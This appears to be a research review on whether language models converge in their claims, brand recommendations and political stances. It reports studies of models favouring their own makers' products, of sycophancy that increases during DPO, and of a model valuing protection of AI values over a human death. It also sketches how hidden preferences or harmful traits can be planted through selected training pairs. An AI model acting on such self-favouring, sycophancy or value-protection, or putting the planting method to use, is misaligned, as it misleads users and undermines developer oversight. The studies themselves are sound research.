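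The researchers measured variety as an effective number of claims, exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each group's share. Two equally common claims count as 2, but if one makes up 90% and the other 10%, they count as about 1.4. GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged 2,621 claims per topic. The top pages from a Google search, at most 40 per topic, averaged 3,110, which is 18.7% more. (University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) says GPT-5 falls short by 18.7%, but the shortfall is about 16%.) The true gap is probably larger, because the researchers could not fully correct for the smaller sample of search results.

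Models made more varied claims when they could draw on search results, and larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) also found that leading models often reduce a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones. These results concern how varied a single model's answers are. Two models could each make a narrow range of claims and still differ from each other, so the comparison with a web search does not show that models from different developers agree.

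This distinction also helps reconcile two findings about whether models are becoming more alike. Wright and colleagues found that newer models covered a wider range of claims than older ones in every family except Alibaba's Qwen. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 and found that answers from different developers' models had become more similar. On a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average similarity between developers rose from about 0.50 to just over 0.60. On the Infinity-Chat requests, it rose only from about 0.66 to 0.68. Both findings can be true because each model could give a wider range of answers while overlapping more with other models.

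But the rise in similarity may partly reflect style. In the unusual-uses test, Patel and colleagues computed one embedding from each model's whole list of ideas, so a format that newer models share could make the lists look more alike. Parikh's exact matching avoids this problem, and it showed no overall trend after separating small and large models. The GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional over successive releases, while several of Anthropic's newer Claude models became less so.

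### Where the sameness enters training

If the shared answers come from pretraining, a common web crawl is a plausible source. If they appear only afterwards, the examples and judgements that developers use in post-training are a more likely source. Researchers can compare the two stages in models whose developers publish a copy after each one. Parikh gave the 96 requests to three such series of models. Two are Olmo models, and the third, Tülu 3, builds on Meta's Llama 3.1 base model. The table gives the share of answers that matched the panel's most common answer.

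| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

The largest change came with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in all three, though part of that jump is trivial because many of a base model's replies are not answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning changed little here, although DPO has a clearer effect on brand answers.

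Parikh therefore also compared the probabilities the models assigned to the panel's most common answers, about six per category. These can be measured even when a model doesn't give a proper answer. The base models already ranked the modal answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. SFT did not raise that share, but in the largest model it increased the modal answer's portion of the candidates' total probability from 44% to 58%. The preference was mostly present after pretraining, and SFT made the model answer in line with it.

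"Serendipity" may be an exception. The base version of Olmo 3.1 32B never picked the word in 199 attempts, but after SFT it picked it 14% of the time. The share then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. The word occurs in only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples, but some of those examples contain a simulated random-word tool that returns "serendipity" most often. Since a language model wrote the tool's output, that model's preference for the word may have passed to Olmo through the training data. No one has retrained Olmo without these examples to check.

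The choice of SFT data also affects how much variety a model loses. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much 16 answers from the same model differed in meaning, across 15 tasks, for two versions of Olmo 3 7B. One version reasons before it answers and learned from the output of two teacher models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. SFT removed 62% of the base model's variety, and DPO a further 4%. The other version answers directly and learned from a wider range of sources. It lost 38% at SFT and 23% at DPO. Both ended with little more than a third of the original variety.

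Developers built the direct version from the reasoning version after its SFT, so the broader data restored some of the variety that the narrower data had removed. Some of the loss of variety was desirable, since a model that stops making mistakes gives fewer different answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on one set of programming tasks and 83% remained on a test of following formatting instructions.

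Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, went further by changing the SFT data. They trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general request-and-answer examples and 30 metaphors in the form "[topic] is a …". None of the metaphors concerned the five topics they planned to test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the comparisons they expected from the model. The trained model still favoured one comparison for every topic except hope. The SFT data could not have supplied these favourites, so they must have come from pretraining.

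The researchers then added one metaphor for each topic to the training data and sampled 100 answers per topic. When the added metaphor used the comparison the model already favoured, that comparison appeared in 48% to 92% of the answers. When it used the model's sixth most common comparison, the figure was 1% to 12%. Food metaphors, which the model had never produced, had no effect. After training on an example that compared time to a sandwich, the model still called time a river in 48% of its answers.

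Base models also repeated metaphors without any further training when prompted to answer as an assistant. Given only the start of a sentence to complete, they produced varied metaphors. When Fortier and colleagues put a cheerful assistant's opening words before the same sentence, Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while Olmo 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge, but their most common metaphors for nostalgia all differed.

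Three developers had pretrained these models separately, so the agreement on doubt and language fits the idea that shared pretraining text is the source. Copying is still possible, because recent web crawls contain chatbot output. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 needed less prompting than the others because its pretraining data may have included more assistant-style text. The models disagreed on time and nostalgia, but they should have agreed on those too if they had simply absorbed the same favourites from the same pages.

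Developers can also change a model's answers substantially after pretraining. DeepSeek's V3.2 and V3-0324 descend from the same base model, but Parikh measured a surprisal of 3.23 bits for V3.2 and 1.61 for V3-0324. Their most common answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories. Most of the gap in surprisal came from more random sampling, and the gap narrowed to about half a bit when Parikh requested the least random setting.

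Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify a preference but not introduce one. However, their model began to use an implausible metaphor about time after the training data included 5 to 7 copies of it, compared with one copy for a familiar metaphor. Someone who wanted to plant a preference could therefore promote an unknown brand, though a brand that models already tend to mention would be easier. The model was trained on about 1,000 examples and went through them up to 15 times. Fortier and colleagues did not test how many copies would be needed among the millions of examples in a commercial model's SFT data.

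## The same brand recommendations from 102 models

Recommending a product, unlike naming a tree, requires a judgement about which one is best. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) tested whether models still agree when they have to make such a judgement. The study covered 102 models and 42 categories of products and services, from soda to cloud providers. The most common answer was Nike when models were asked to name a running shoe brand, and Brooks when they were asked to recommend one.

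### Naming a brand and picking one

Parikh asked about each category in four ways. Three were single requests to "name", "choose" or "recommend" a brand and reply with the name only. The fourth was a short conversation in which the model first answered "Can you recommend a running shoe brand?", usually with a list, and then "Which one would you pick?" Each model answered the single requests eight times and had the conversation four times. In 17% of the conversations, the model didn't choose a single brand.

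In the table, the consensus brand is the most common answer across all models. A model's own named brand is the one it gives most often when asked to name one.

| Request | Answers that match the model's own named brand | Categories (of 42) with a different consensus brand |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 89% | 0 |
| Choose | 73% | 6 |
| Recommend | 57% | 16 |
| Recommend, then pick | 31% | 26 |

When picking a brand rather than naming one, the models switched from Chrome to Firefox, Google to DuckDuckGo, Delta to Singapore Airlines and WhatsApp to Signal. Parikh describes the picked brands as mostly niche and specialist. Brooks and Sierra Nevada beer fit that description, but the models also picked Apple laptops, Sony cameras and Hyundai electric cars. All 26 changes were away from the brand that first comes to mind.

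Random choice could explain the fall from 89% to 31%, but not the models' agreement on what they picked instead. The named brand appeared in 83% of the lists, and models picked it from 37% of those, slightly more than the 30% expected from a random draw. If every model listed the same four brands and picked one at random, each brand would get about 25% of the picks. The consensus brand averaged 60% to 69% of answers for each of the last three requests, compared with 76% for "name".

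Chance variation does not explain the changes, since two halves of the "name" answers had the same consensus brand in every category. The pattern also held within each of the 12 developers that had at least three models in the panel. For a subset of 14 models, two rewordings of "recommend" left the consensus unchanged in at least 34 of 39 categories. The conversation's format does matter, however. When Parikh asked "Which running shoe brand would you pick?" as a single question, with a one-name reply, the consensus changed in only 15 categories. Writing a list first seems to make a model more likely to choose a brand other than the obvious one.

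The clearest exception to the agreement was the AI assistant category. Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers, while other developers' models recommended it in 15%. This favouritism did not extend to other products. Google's models recommended Google search and Chrome less often than other companies' models did. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, found a similar bias when they asked 21 models about 206 negative news stories. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were relatively lenient about their own makers, while those from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear sign of this bias. Such loyalty makes models from different companies disagree, so it cannot explain why they all prefer Brooks.

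Current web pages do not seem to explain it either. Parikh gave Claude Opus 5.5 access to web search and repeated the conversation in all 42 categories. The model never searched, yet it switched away from the named brand in 25 of the 26 categories where the panel had.

### Where in training the pick changes

To find out when models acquire these preferences, Parikh compared the training stages of the three open series from the one-word study (Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3.1 32B and Tülu 3 8B).

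The base models completed sentences instead of answering requests. Given "If you want a good web browser, I recommend", Tülu's base model continued with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples. Given "A well-known web browser is", it continued with Chrome in 10. Parikh ran this comparison in the 16 categories where the recommended brand differs from the named one. The advice wording raised the recommended brand's share in 7 to 10 of them, depending on the base model, and lowered it in at most one. Pretraining had therefore already associated some brands with being well known and others with being recommended.

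Parikh then gave the models at every training stage the same list of three brands, which included the panel's named and picked brands. The reply began with "I'd pick", and Parikh measured the probability of each brand as the next words. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) left the picked brand's share, relative to the named brand, close to its level in the base model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raised it by 24, 11 and 16 percentage points, and reinforcement learning then changed it little. The table compares these steps with two other measures, for which the models chose from lists they had written themselves after SFT.

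| Model | DPO step, fixed list | DPO step, own lists (probabilities) | DPO step, own lists (actual picks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | +24 | +14 | +2 |
| Tülu 3 8B | +11 | +9 | +11 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | +16 | +14 | +15 |

For Olmo 3 7B, DPO changed the probabilities but hardly changed the model's picks, which moved only during reinforcement learning, from 36% to 42%. The evidence that DPO is the decisive stage is therefore firm in two series and weaker in the third. All three series come from the same laboratory and share much of their training recipe, so they are not independent confirmations. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning moved in the same direction on the fixed list, from 58% to 79%, but without intermediate versions we can't tell at which stage this happened.

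DPO can also strengthen whatever a model already found likely as a side effect, but this doesn't seem to explain the picked brands. If it did, the picked brand would usually be the base model's second choice when it names a brand, and this was true in only 2 or 3 of the 26 categories. DPO tended to favour brands that the base model found less obvious, though the correlations were weak (−0.14 to −0.23) and account for about 5% of the variation at most.

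These results seem to conflict with the one-word study, in which SFT was the largest step. Fortier and colleagues likewise found that a model's answers to open-ended requests were already very similar after SFT, and that DPO added only a little. One reason for the difference is that the one-word study counted free answers, so part of its SFT step came from base models learning to answer at all. The fixed list avoids this because every stage has to continue the words "I'd pick". The requests also differ, since naming a tree depends on what comes to mind and picking a shoe depends on what counts as better, which is what DPO trains.

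A model can also change its recommendation without becoming more repetitive. If it answers Nike 60% of the time before DPO and Brooks 60% of the time afterwards, its answers are as uniform as before. The effects of the two stages overlap, though. When Parikh asked Olmo 3.1 32B for a recommendation without giving it a list, its preference also changed considerably at SFT.

### Whether judge models supply the taste

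The DPO training pairs hardly mention these brands, so a direct preference for them in the data probably doesn't explain the step's effect. Parikh searched Olmo 3's 260,000 preference pairs for requests that combine one of the 26 categories with a word such as "recommend" or "best", and recorded the first brand in each answer. The panel's picked brand came first in 3 preferred answers and 1 rejected answer, and its named brand came first in 5 of each. Even if the search missed nine out of ten relevant examples, only about 30 preferred answers would have favoured the picked brand. Tülu's data was similarly sparse. The search could not detect indirect associations, such as a general liking for independent companies.

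The same training step also affected choices unrelated to brands. When Olmo 3 7B was asked to choose a sauce, the probability of pesto rose from 5% in the base model to 27% after SFT and 67% after DPO, while ketchup fell from 72% to 6%. Sauce is an extreme case. Across 23 everyday categories, Parikh measured how much more "choose" favours the panel's chosen answer than "name" does. In terms of odds, DPO increased that advantage by a factor of about 1.5 for Olmo 3 7B and 1.1 to 1.2 for the other two models.

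Parikh suspects that the taste comes from the models used to judge which answer in a pair is better. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o rated answers from a pool of 22 models, and the top-rated answer became the preferred one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the two methods used for Olmo 3. GPT-4.1 judged 125,000 pairs. For another 125,000, the developers used no judge and treated an answer from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B as better than one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

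If judges reward answers that sound like an informed reviewer's, a student model might learn to answer like one, and then recommend the brands that it had seen reviewers recommend in pretraining. The judge would not need to have seen any brands. In principle, a judge's verdicts alone can pass on a preference. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) found this in a controlled experiment in which the judge and student were copies of the same model.

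Parikh tested the hypothesis directly only on Tülu, because GPT-4o was the sole judge of its preference data. In categories where GPT-4o recommends a different brand from the base model's favourite, the model from each training stage chose from a list containing both. DPO moved the choice towards GPT-4o's brand by 8 points, with a 90% interval of 2 to 14. Parikh queried a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the data, so the brands it recommended only approximate the judge's.

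A more basic problem is that models largely agree on what to recommend, so GPT-4o's pick will often be the panel's pick too. The same model moved 11 points towards the panel's picks, and the 8 points may be part of that broader shift. A stricter test would use only categories where GPT-4o disagrees with other models.

The equivalent test on Olmo found no change distinguishable from zero. Parikh treated Qwen3-32B as the teacher because it wrote the preferred answer in half of the pairs. The two Olmo models moved by −4 and +3 points relative to Qwen's brands.

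Research on another trait suggests that this test may have looked for the wrong brand. Blank and colleagues measured how often Olmo 3 7B abandons a correct answer when a user objects. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO, although they found no example of this behaviour in the preference data. Qwen3-32B gives in to objections about 22 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. When the researchers trained a student model only on pairs of answers from these two models, its rate reached 35%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers reduced the rate to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the ratio of the teachers' rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the students' rates.

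The student therefore learned how the two teachers differ, which does not always match what the larger one prefers. Suppose the larger teacher picks Nike 60% of the time and Brooks 40%, while the smaller one picks Nike 90% and Brooks 10%. The larger teacher prefers Nike, but its odds of picking Brooks are six times the smaller teacher's. DPO could then move a student towards Brooks, and a test that looked for the larger teacher's favourite would miss the shift. Whether brand preferences pass to students in this way is untested.

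### Longer requests and other audits

Parikh's requests contain no information about the buyer. Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, used more specific ones, such as which customer-management software suits estate agents. Żatuchin put each of 250 queries about five industries to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's sonar-pro five times. Of ten brands selected for each industry, a system's top brand for a query was the one it mentioned in the most answers. All three systems had the same top brand for 57.2% of queries in February 2026 and 60.8% in September.

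Żatuchin, who is affiliated with the brand-visibility company Rankfor.AI, compares the February figure with 5.9%, the rate expected if each system named its usual brands regardless of the query. This baseline is too weak to establish excess agreement. Suppose each of ten brands is the best answer to a tenth of the queries, and three independent experts always know which brand is best. The experts would always agree, but a baseline that ignores the query would predict agreement only 1% of the time. The audit therefore shows that the systems respond to queries in similar ways, which could reflect shared knowledge as much as shared taste.

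The figure also depends on how the program recognises brands. An earlier version of the audit reported 41.6%, partly because the program had mistaken letters in words such as "they" for the consulting firm EY. Most of the comparison queries mention brands, but leaving out that group hardly changed the result (56.0%, against 7.9% under the null model). GPT-5.2 and Gemini, which answered without searching the web, agreed with each other on 74% of queries. Each agreed with Perplexity, which always searches, on about 64%. This is consistent with training being one source of the agreement, although the systems also differ in other ways.

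Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared short and detailed requests in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*. They asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for up to five brands in each of five categories, 40 times per model. For cordless drills, DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi appeared in all 240 lists, so only the order differed. Craftsman drills and L.L.Bean hiking jackets never appeared.

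The researchers then described a buyer in each request, such as someone who watches tutorials and spends weekends building things. Craftsman appeared in 35.4% of these lists and L.L.Bean in 5.4%. When requests borrowed wording from the brands' own marketing, the figures rose to 81.3% and 88.5%. The models had therefore learned about both brands, but they named them less often when a request only described an ordinary buyer.

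Detailed requests can therefore change which brands appear, though these two examples are weak evidence of the typical size of the effect. Malthouse and colleagues chose both brands because neither had appeared before, so their shares could only rise. The pooled figures also don't show whether the models still agreed with one another. A share of 35.4% could mean that two of the six models nearly always mentioned Craftsman, or that all six sometimes did.

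Product details can also outweigh a well-known name. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, gave three models lists of ten skincare products that were identical except for the brand, one real and nine invented. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. But when an invented brand was rated about 0.075 stars higher, it won half the time. At the smallest rating advantage tested, GPT-4o-mini chose the invented brand in 92% of cases and Claude Sonnet in 22%. A familiar name mostly decided the outcome when nothing else distinguished the products, as happens when a request gives no details.

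Commercial assistants that search the web are even less consistent. In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026), rewording a request lowered the overlap between recommended brands by 21 to 32 points compared with repeating it verbatim, and adding a constraint lowered it by 37 to 48 points. Small changes in wording led the assistants to retrieve different pages, which contained different brands. The panel's consensus can therefore stay stable under rewording, as in Parikh's test, while the list a single user sees changes considerably.

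In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion from Parikh. They asked three systems 80 shopping questions for the Italian market and compared how often 1,176 brands appeared. The most popular fifth of brands, measured by Google searches for their names, appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. Allowing web search did not reduce this advantage, but adding a short description of the buyer reduced it somewhat.

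The two findings are compatible because models can favor a brand other than the market leader and still rarely recommend small companies. Parikh compared the best-known brand in a category with the one that models prefer to it, while Monaco and colleagues compared well-known brands with hundreds of less familiar ones. Brooks, for example, is less famous than Nike but far more famous than most shoe brands.

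### Agreement without a known attacker

None of these studies identified anyone who had planted a preference. Most of the brands the models picked have real followings among people who know the category, and base models already associated many of them with advice. Ordinary web text and training could produce the whole pattern.

When models agree on a brand other than the market leader, that is therefore weaker evidence that someone planted the preference than it might seem. In Parikh's panel, the consensus pick averaged at least 60% of answers, so three randomly chosen models would all name it at least about 22% of the time. If a planted preference made agreement certain, seeing all three agree would raise the probability of planting from 1% to no more than about 4.5%. This estimate assumes that nobody planted the preferences in the panel, and it applies only to brands that already have a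 following.

The findings also make planting harder to rule out. A developer who searched the preference data for Brooks would find almost nothing, yet training on that data moved models towards the brand. Someone could in principle exploit this by choosing ordinary-looking pairs that push a model in a particular direction. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), researchers selected 25,000 pairs from a public set of 740,000 and used DPO to pass sycophancy or harmful behaviour to several different student models. Those traits are much broader than a preference for one brand.

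In Parikh's results, DPO favoured brands that pretraining had often already linked with advice, and nobody had deliberately chosen those brands. An attacker trying to promote a particular brand might have more success creating that link in the pretraining text and letting later training strengthen it.

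## Shared political opinions and values

Models from different companies may recommend the same running shoes simply because those shoes are better. That kind of explanation is less likely when the models take the same side on a political question that informed people disagree about. The text they were trained on and the aims of their developers are then more likely causes.

### Stances in essays, articles and speeches

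Many older studies gave models political questionnaires, but a model's multiple-choice answers often differ from the stance it takes when someone asks it to write. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026), in *IssueBench*, therefore built a test from real requests. They collected 1.77 million opening messages that people had sent to chatbots, kept those about politics, grouped them by topic and drew out 212 issues. Annotators removed the topic and any hint of a stance from the writing requests, which left 3,916 templates such as "write a blog about …". Each issue has a neutral wording ("capitalism"), a positive one ("capitalism being good") and a negative one. Combining every issue, wording and template gives 2.49 million prompts. The researchers tested ten models on 636,000 of these prompts, based on 1,000 templates.

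A judge model, Llama 3.1 70B, sorted the answers into six categories: only in favour, mostly in favour, neutral or mixed, mostly against, only against, and refusal. On 500 answers that people had also labelled, it sometimes confused "only" with "mostly" but almost never mistook support for opposition.

Every model had a usual stance on at least 70% of the neutrally worded issues, meaning that at least half of its texts on each of those issues fell into the same category. GPT-4o-mini had a usual stance on 180 of the 212 issues and took a side on 111 of them. It consistently supported gender-inclusive language and lower carbon emissions, and stayed neutral on the ethics of abortion. It also consistently opposed racism and domestic violence, but about 25 of the issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies, where agreement among models needs no special explanation.

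To compare two models, the researchers calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the shares of each model's texts in each category. The divergence is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The average divergence across issues was below 0.03 for every pair of models, and below 0.01 for models of different sizes from the same family. In the 2025 version of *IssueBench*, which covered eight models and left out Grok and DeepSeek, the largest value was 0.02.

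Divergences this small can still reflect noticeable differences. If one model supports a policy in 60% of its texts and opposes it in 40%, and another does the reverse, their divergence is only 0.029. Two models could differ this much on many issues, but an average below 0.03 means they could completely oppose each other on at most 6 of the 212. The study has no baseline for how similar two unrelated writers would be, and some of the similarity may come from the shared templates, since anyone asked for a manifesto is likely to write advocacy.

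The models differed most on two issues, both concerning China. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, the only models tested from Chinese developers, often wrote neutrally about internet restrictions in China, while the others were critical. Qwen and DeepSeek also usually wrote favourably about China's political system.

Users can override most of these stances. GPT-4o-mini wrote in favour of 167 issues and against 197 when asked to. But across the ten models, the more often a model supported an issue by default, the less often it wrote a purely negative text about it on request (correlation of −0.58). A model's default opinion can therefore affect even users who ask for the opposite one.

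For 20 of the issues, Röttger and colleagues could compare the models with American visitors to iSideWith, a website where people vote on political questions. Each group's score on an issue is the share in favour minus the share against, so it ranges from −1 to 1. On same-sex marriage, the models scored 0.91 to 0.95 and Republican voters −0.24. On the death penalty, the models scored around −0.5, while Democratic voters were almost evenly split at −0.04. The models' scores differed from Democrats' by 0.27 on average and from Republicans' by 0.77, and they were closer to Democrats' on 17 of the 20 issues.

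The visitors chose to take part, and 20 issues may not represent American politics as a whole. The voter and model scores also measure slightly different things, because voters had to answer yes or no while models could write neutral texts. A model that never took a side would score 0, the same as an evenly divided party. This difference could shift the distances somewhat, but it does not explain why the models fall on the Democratic side so often.

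Newer models vary more in how openly they take sides. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a Washington Post investigation in which GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both perspectives in 93% of cases.

### The Swedish election of 2026

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, repeated the exercise in Swedish before the parliamentary election of September 2026. They took 97 policy propositions from online questionnaires that match voters with parties, added 10 of their own, and put each one, in the same three wordings, into 77 IssueBench templates. Six models produced 148,302 responses, 146,350 of them usable.

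Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each text's stance, and the researchers had not yet finished checking its labels against human ones. They scored each text from 2 (only in favour) to −2 (only against) and averaged the scores for each proposition. For example, Grok wrote 74 texts with a classifiable stance on whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender. 11 were only in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 only against, so its score was (22 + 1 − 17 − 40) / 74, or −0.46.

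The table shows how each model compared with the other five on neutrally worded prompts. The last two columns count the propositions, out of 107, on which at least half of a model's texts were neutral or only in favour.

| Model | Average correlation with the others | Average difference in score | Mostly neutral | Mostly only in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 31 | 21 |
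| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 | 0.24 | 43 | 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.81 | 0.26 | 11 | 38 |
| Mistral Large | 0.79 | 0.26 | 22 | 31 |
| ChatGPT | 0.77 | 0.43 | 77 | 2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 9 | 50 |

Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral had similar profiles, although their developers are in three different countries. ChatGPT ranked the propositions in nearly the same order, but its scores were closer to neutral, so they differ a lot from those of the other four even though the correlation is high. Grok ranked the propositions differently. It supported making health and school staff report undocumented migrants (1.22, against an average of −0.03 for the other models) and supported prison sentences for children more strongly (1.40 against 0.63). It opposed a third legal gender, which the others supported (0.83).

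However, the prompts that Bruinsma and colleagues call neutral often asked for a supporting case, such as an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. This may explain why no model opposed any proposition in half or more of its texts, and why the five models other than Grok supported both a third legal gender and the repeal of the Gender Recognition Act (0.79), two proposals from opposite political camps. Grok wrote one-sided support more often than any other model, which could account for part of its higher scores on migration and crime but cannot explain its opposition to a third legal gender. A general push towards support also cannot explain why the other models rank the propositions so similarly.

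The comparison with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties was less clear than the American one. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, though Grok was almost equally close to the centre-right Moderates. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The method also makes the parties hard to separate. Each party's position is −2, −1, 1 or 2, so a model that always wrote neutrally would be at least one point away from every party.

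### Fitting a scale to a model's choices

A model that argues for lower emissions may only be following a pattern for essays on that subject. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models have values that are consistent across many different choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, showed them in pairs to 23 models, and asked each model which outcome it would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

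The researchers then gave every outcome a position on a scale of utility, which measures how strongly a model prefers it. They assumed that an outcome's utility varies from one choice to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ[(μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)]

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Suppose a model prefers receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property in 84% of trials. Since Φ(1) is 0.84, and if the square root equals 1, the parrot is one unit higher on the scale. At 98%, it would be two units higher.

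Any single pair fits such a scale, so testing the scale requires combining pairs. If the parrot is one unit above property rights, and property rights are one unit above a third outcome with the same variance, the model should choose the parrot over the third outcome about 98% of the time. Larger models' choices fitted such predictions better and were less often circular. The largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of cases.

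Mazeika and colleagues also found that models' utilities became more alike as the models became more capable, and they suggest overlapping pretraining data as the cause. Part of this convergence could come from the more capable models' greater consistency alone. If two models had identical values but random noise made up half of the variation in each one's measured utilities, the measurements would correlate at only about 0.5. If noise made up a tenth, the correlation would be about 0.9, with no change in either model's values. A fair comparison of small and large models would have to correct for this difference in noise.

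In a separate test with 150 US policy proposals, the models clustered together on a map of political preferences, away from many politicians. But the researchers used Llama 3.3 70B to simulate the politicians. If Llama exaggerated their views, the models would look closer together by comparison than they are.

The same group later applied the method to named people, companies and countries in Phan, Mazeika and colleagues' *AI Values Dashboard* (2026), which shows rankings for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. Each model answers questions such as which of two people it trusts more to do the right thing, then answers again with the order of the two options swapped. The Center for AI Safety converts the choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a 400-point lead means 10 to 1 odds of being chosen. It drops refusals, so if a model avoids comparing politicians, its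 ranking of them is based only on the pairs it did compare. The dashboard's summary reports clear differences in whom the models favour and trust. This could mean that the models rate some people above others or that the models disagree with each other, and only disagreement between models would count against convergence.

### Whether these values are stable and affect behaviour

The dashboard describes its results as each model's own preferences. That description is accurate only if the preferences stay much the same across different kinds of work. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* with 50 outcomes and five models from four companies. Each model made its choices both with no context and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

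The order of the outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. But 61% of outcomes moved significantly in rank between at least one of the ten pairs of contexts. When each outcome is compared separately for each pair, 22% of the comparisons show a significant change.

Ratios between utilities were much less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest, so a model that valued one outcome twice as highly as another in one context might value it almost five times as highly in another. This weakens some of the best-known results of *Utility Engineering*, such as the finding that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In the new study, for six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there when it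 was writing a school essay, but it did so for none of the regions when given no context.

Trhlik and colleagues also asked the models to compare 15 countries on qualities such as beauty and culture. Changing the context significantly altered Llama 3.3 70B's rankings in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for rewording the question and 5% for changing the temperature. All five models ranked countries of the Global South higher when writing a video script and those of the Global North higher with no context, each relative to its own average. Models can therefore agree without having fixed values, because the same context changes their answers in similar ways.

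Zhou and Ackerman (2026) raise a different objection in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. The utility scales they fitted to seven models correctly predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models for essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Each pair of prompts included one outcome from the top third of the model's ranking and one from the bottom third.

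The rankings did not seem to work like human desires, because the models did not try detectably harder for the outcomes they preferred. Judge models that could not see the promise chose the work done for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were capable of better work, since work done after a direct appeal to make an effort won 76.8% of comparisons. Consequences did have some effect, because when success would fund something plainly harmful, the work won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no stated consequence.

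This is good evidence against treating a model's ranking as a set of goals that it pursues. It is weaker evidence about advice, where a preference can affect the answer without motivating any effort. For example, a model can argue for a policy or recommend a brand that it favours. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models' measured preferences predicted their advice on donations but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

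### Why models might share opinions

Overlapping pretraining text could give models similar opinions if pages that favour one side are more numerous or more persuasive in every developer's web crawl. Röttger and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing only the pretraining data changed models' political leanings. But all ten models in their own study had already been post-trained, so its results cannot show when the opinions appeared. The exceptions on China are also ambiguous, because Qwen and DeepSeek may have been pretrained on more text from inside China, or their developers may have trained them to avoid criticising the government.

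Similar aims in post-training could also lead models to the same opinions, even without any common training text. Under OpenAI's guidelines, its models should encourage fairness and kindness. A model that learned this might support same-sex marriage even if nobody had chosen a position on it. If other companies also want their assistants to be fair and kind, their models could reach the same opinion independently. Röttger and colleagues also mention a study in which models trained to be truthful tended to lean left.

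ChatGPT's neutrality in Sweden fits this explanation because it ranked the propositions much as other models did but gave more cautious answers. Grok's differences also fit because they are on subjects where a chatbot marketed as a conservative alternative might be expected to differ. *What Futures Do AI Models Want?* (Gundlach, 2026) found a similar pattern in a small exploratory test about the future of AI. Models from different developers mostly agreed, but they disagreed sharply about human authority, with Anthropic's models standing out. None of these studies observed the training, so they cannot rule out differences in pretraining data as another explanation.

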